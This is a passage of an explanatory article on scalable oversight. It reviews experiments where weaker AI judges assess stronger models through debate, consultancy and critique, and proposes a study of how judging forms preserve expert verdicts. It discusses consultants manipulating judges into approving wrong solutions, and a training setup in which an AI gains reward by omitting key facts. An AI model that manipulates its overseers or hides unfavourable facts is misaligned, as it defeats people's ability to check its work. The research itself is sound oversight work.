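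If a judge knows that exactly one of two supplied answers is right, she can also reason by elimination, because a fatal mistake in one means the other is right. This doesn't work if an AI writes two flood reports that each have an independent 50% chance of being sound. Finding a fatal mistake in one report leaves the other's chance at 50%.

Removing the answer options can change results for the AI that answers as well as for the judge. When Chandak and colleagues (2025) turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, the ranking of the AI models they tested changed.

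### Choosing a side, and choosing a baseline

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. In one version, called open debate, an AI chose which of two fixed answers to defend, and its opponent had to defend the other. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the reading experiments.

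How much debate improves on consultancy depends heavily on whether the consultant is assigned its answer or chooses it. In the earlier studies, researchers assigned the answer at random, so the consultant argued for the wrong one half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. A debate that produced 75% accuracy would beat the first version of consultancy and lose to the second.

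This is one reason why Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference, which is how much more reward an AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which could use a calculator. The table uses a version of the measure in which 0 means that honesty brings no advantage and 2 is the maximum.

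| Procedure | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides without any argument | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate beat consultancy by more than a point but beat the unaided judge by less than 0.2 points. The researchers attribute consultancy doing worse than no help to the conversation making the judge easier to manipulate. Comparing debate only with consultancy can therefore make debate look far more useful than it is.

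The test was small, and its models are old. It still relied on fixed answers, because the researchers had to tell the AI which answer was true and which was false before comparing the rewards. They suggest extending the measure to answers with quality ratings. For the flood reports, the engineer would have to supply those ratings.

### When both answers can be wrong

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026), debaters wrote their own answers to programming problems and to visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI set. In one format, two debaters each wrote a solution and the judge could accept both, one or neither. In the other, one AI wrote a solution and argued about it with a critic.

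Debate led to less accurate verdicts than the matching form of consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied with it in four, and led to more accurate verdicts in one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both solutions were wrong. On programming problems, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right in 11% of these cases after debate and 62% after consultancy. In the same setting, the judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate.

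Elasky and Nakasako think the judge watched two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. That inference would have been correct in the two-answer experiments. It fails here because neither debater was guaranteed to be right, and it would also fail for an official watching two AIs defend two unsound flood reports.

The result comes from small models. The worst case was also fairly rare, since both debaters solved the programming problem in 82% of rounds. Encouragingly, when the researchers generated four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one, debate improved on the logic puzzles while consultancy hardly changed. In the single-solution format with the GPT-5 models, debate rose from 72.6% to 80.1% and overtook consultancy, which fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

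### A critic who is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported better results with stronger models. They used a procedure called proposer-critic debate to test whether a weaker judge could label a stronger model's answer as correct or incorrect, which it would have to do to supply training rewards.

1. The proposer writes a solution to the problem.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree.
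3. Both make two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round.
4. The judge, who can see the problem and everything the two have written, decides whether the solution is correct.

In the matching version of consultancy, the proposer writes a solution and defends it, and there is no critic. The proposer never has to defend an answer it considers wrong, which removes the weakness of the older consultancy experiments.

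The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1 because many of the solutions were correct, and a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. The score begins with a separate calculation for each type of verdict:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "correct", a hit is a correct solution that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong one that it approves, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. The F1 for "incorrect" works the same way with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.87 for "correct" and 0.60 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.73. A judge that approved all 100 would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.41.

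The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the logic test in the February experiments. Macro-F1 was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of five debater-judge pairings, and not significantly different for the other two. The 7-point gain came from rerunning one successful pairing with simpler instructions for the judge, which cut its gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

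The following month, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three sets of hard mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100 for all eight combinations of task and models. "Solution only" means the judge saw the proposer's solution but no further argument, and "one critique" means it also saw the critic's opening statement.

| Task, debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
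|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
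| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The researchers count five of the eight combinations as successes for debate. But the mathematics results look weaker when compared with the first column. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. The consultant's speeches made the judge worse, mostly by persuading it to agree, and debate only avoided that harm. In the four successful combinations without gpt-oss, debate also beat showing the solution alone, by 5 to 19 points.

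In the May experiments, most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. For the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

In the successful pairings, the later speeches rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw one critique agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who only needs a label for each solution could therefore stop after the first critique. On the programming problems, two independent consultants, used to match debate's extra computation, still did worse than debate.

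### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked when two conditions held. The critic had to recognise correct solutions better than the judge did when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to check the critic's statements instead of summarising them.

The benefit of debate depended on whether the critic was better at checking solutions than the particular judge it was paired with. The general principle that checking is easier than producing didn't predict where debate would help, because every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in pairings that did not benefit. The models solved 60% to 74% of problems but scored 76% to 91% at classifying solutions.

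The researchers examined the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see how the judges used the critique. In the successful pairings, judges tested the solution themselves in 78% to 100% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. The small Qwen judge also did less of its own testing when it had a critique to summarise.

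The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiments can't show whether either would be enough by itself. The models that benefited were also more capable.

The June analysis also gives reason to doubt how independently the judges worked. The stronger Qwen judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right, but in only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping" the critic despite instructions to work out the answer itself, although critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would lower the judge's score anyway. In the May experiments, the successful judges' macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's.

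If the judge only repeats the critic's verdict, a developer could use that verdict directly. A separate judge is useful for catching a mistaken or dishonest critic, but training did not reward the critics in these experiments for deceiving anyone. The judge could also see everything needed to solve the problem, whereas the official lacks the survey.

### The dispute over the measure

A debate researcher objected in the comments on the June update that macro-F1 favours balanced verdicts. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge guesses. Its macro-F1 averages 0.50 if it calls half of them correct but about 0.40 if it calls 90% of them correct, even though its accuracy is 50% in both cases. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so it could score worse than debate even if neither helped the judge tell right from wrong.

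Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this property of the measure and calculated its effect. For the stronger Qwen pairing on programming, random verdicts with the same share of approvals would have scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. This difference explains about one point of the 14-point gain. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct solutions approved to the share of wrong ones rejected and subtracts 1, so any random judge averages zero. Debate remained significantly better in all five successful combinations.

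The objection does change how large the benefit looks. In plain accuracy, the five gains were 10.8 and 10.9 points on logic, 7.6 on programming, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics. The stronger Qwen pairing's gain on mathematics was 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy. Both figures are correct, but when bad solutions are rare, macro-F1 gives more weight than accuracy does to rejecting them. That suits a developer who worries most about rewarding bad solutions.

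The same commenter argued that a critic that is allowed to agree is part of a "scaffolded grader" and that oversight research needs to test real opponents. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They plan to train models both with this procedure and in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Another commenter pointed out that each critic and judge came from the same model family and might share blind spots. The researchers said they would test this.

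They are also unsure whether the results will transfer to fuzzier tasks, where arguments may be harder to break into parts. They suggest that a critic might expose a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal or a flaw in an experiment's design, but they haven't tested this. Another recent study, by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), is *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

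### Judging long reports

Most evidence about long outputs comes from AI judges working without debaters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, point out that the outputs in common tests of AI judges average fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The outputs in their own test, LongJudgeBench, average 9,250 tokens and include research reports, surveys of scientific literature, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Experts supplied the reference verdicts.

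Eight AI judges assessed the outputs with and without a rubric or reference material. Average accuracy across all 32 combinations of judge and help was 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Choosing at random between two outputs would give 50%, but many of the judges scored each output separately, and a tie counted as wrong unless the experts had also called a tie. Some of the low figures therefore reflect judges failing to separate two outputs rather than preferring the worse one. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 but none of the strongest current models.

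Giving the judge help raised accuracy most when the task had a single correct answer. Reference material raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when the judge had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning ended in the right answer. Rubrics raised accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on another, which kept the tables, figures and layout of real documents. Rubrics lowered accuracy on the medical reviews. Results from outputs with a single correct answer are therefore a poor guide to how well the same help will work on reports.

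Accuracy fell as outputs grew longer on three of the six datasets but showed no such trend on the other three, so length alone did not explain the difficulty. Some judges also gave high scores to outputs that covered a topic broadly but barely answered the question. One user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The resulting report had about 12,000 tokens, mostly general material, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge could similarly overrate a long flood report that contains little about the ground.

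The order of two long outputs also mattered more than Subramanian had found with strong judges on short ones. After the outputs were swapped, judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.6% to 78.7% of the creative-writing pairs, depending on the model. Creative writing has no correct answer, which may explain part of the difference.

LongJudgeBench can't show which form of question best preserves an expert's judgment, because each dataset uses only one. For example, the judges scored the research reports one at a time but compared the medical reviews in pairs. A difference in results between the two could come from the form of the question or the subject.

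### How to test preservation directly

A direct test would apply every form of question to the same outputs and compare the results with experts' verdicts on each output as a whole. Nobody would need to supply answers for the judge to choose from.

1. Researchers choose 60 tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people don't. An AI writes four reports for each. The researchers keep every task, even if all four reports on it turn out to be bad.
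2. Two experts with access to all the relevant records judge each report as a whole. They say whether it is fit to use and name the fault that decided the matter.
3. Non-experts judge the same reports in six ways: reading a report as a whole, comparing two, picking the best of four or none, checking a list of claims, marking a rubric, and reading a report with one critique.
4. Every form ends in a decision about whether a report is fit to use, so the researchers can compare them. They fix the time allowed and the rule for combining claim verdicts before they see any results.

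Each judge should use all six forms, but never on reports for the same task. An official who learned about the survey from a critique would remember it when she later checked the claims. Different judges would therefore cover different combinations, until every report had several verdicts in every form. The researchers could then take the majority verdict for each report and calculate

surviving errors = bad reports approved in both forms / bad reports approved when read as a whole

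Suppose officials who read whole reports approve 60 of 100 bad ones. If officials who check claims approve 57 of those 60, 95% of the errors remain. If officials with a rubric approve only 15 of the 60, 25% remain, but if they also approve 20 bad reports that the readers rejected, those are 20 new errors. A comparison should therefore give the share of errors that remain, the number of new errors, and the share of good reports rejected under each form of judging.

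The experts' notes on the deciding fault would help show whether an error arose because the judge failed to recognise a fault in what she received, because the reduction had removed it, or because the AI had never mentioned it. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides annotated errors for this kind of research, which could reduce the work of finding suitable faults.

The 240 reports would be just enough to detect a fairly large effect. If two forms disagree about 30% of reports, detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy four times out of five takes about 230 independent reports. Reports on the same task often share faults, so they are not fully independent, and a real experiment would need more tasks. The expert verdicts would be the main expense, and they would need checking too, because even answer keys for programs can be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests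 in 171 of their 1,140 original programming tasks and unclear instructions in 208. After they repaired the set, judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points.

The same data could show what each form would reward in training. Suppose officials who check claims judge a sound report that discusses the survey 70% likely to be fit to use, because it contains more claims they can't confirm, and a report that omits the survey 85% likely. The agent score difference is log 0.70 − log 0.85, or about −0.19, so the AI would score higher by leaving the survey out. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average, because a form that rewards honesty on 59 tasks could still reward a dangerous omission on the sixtieth.
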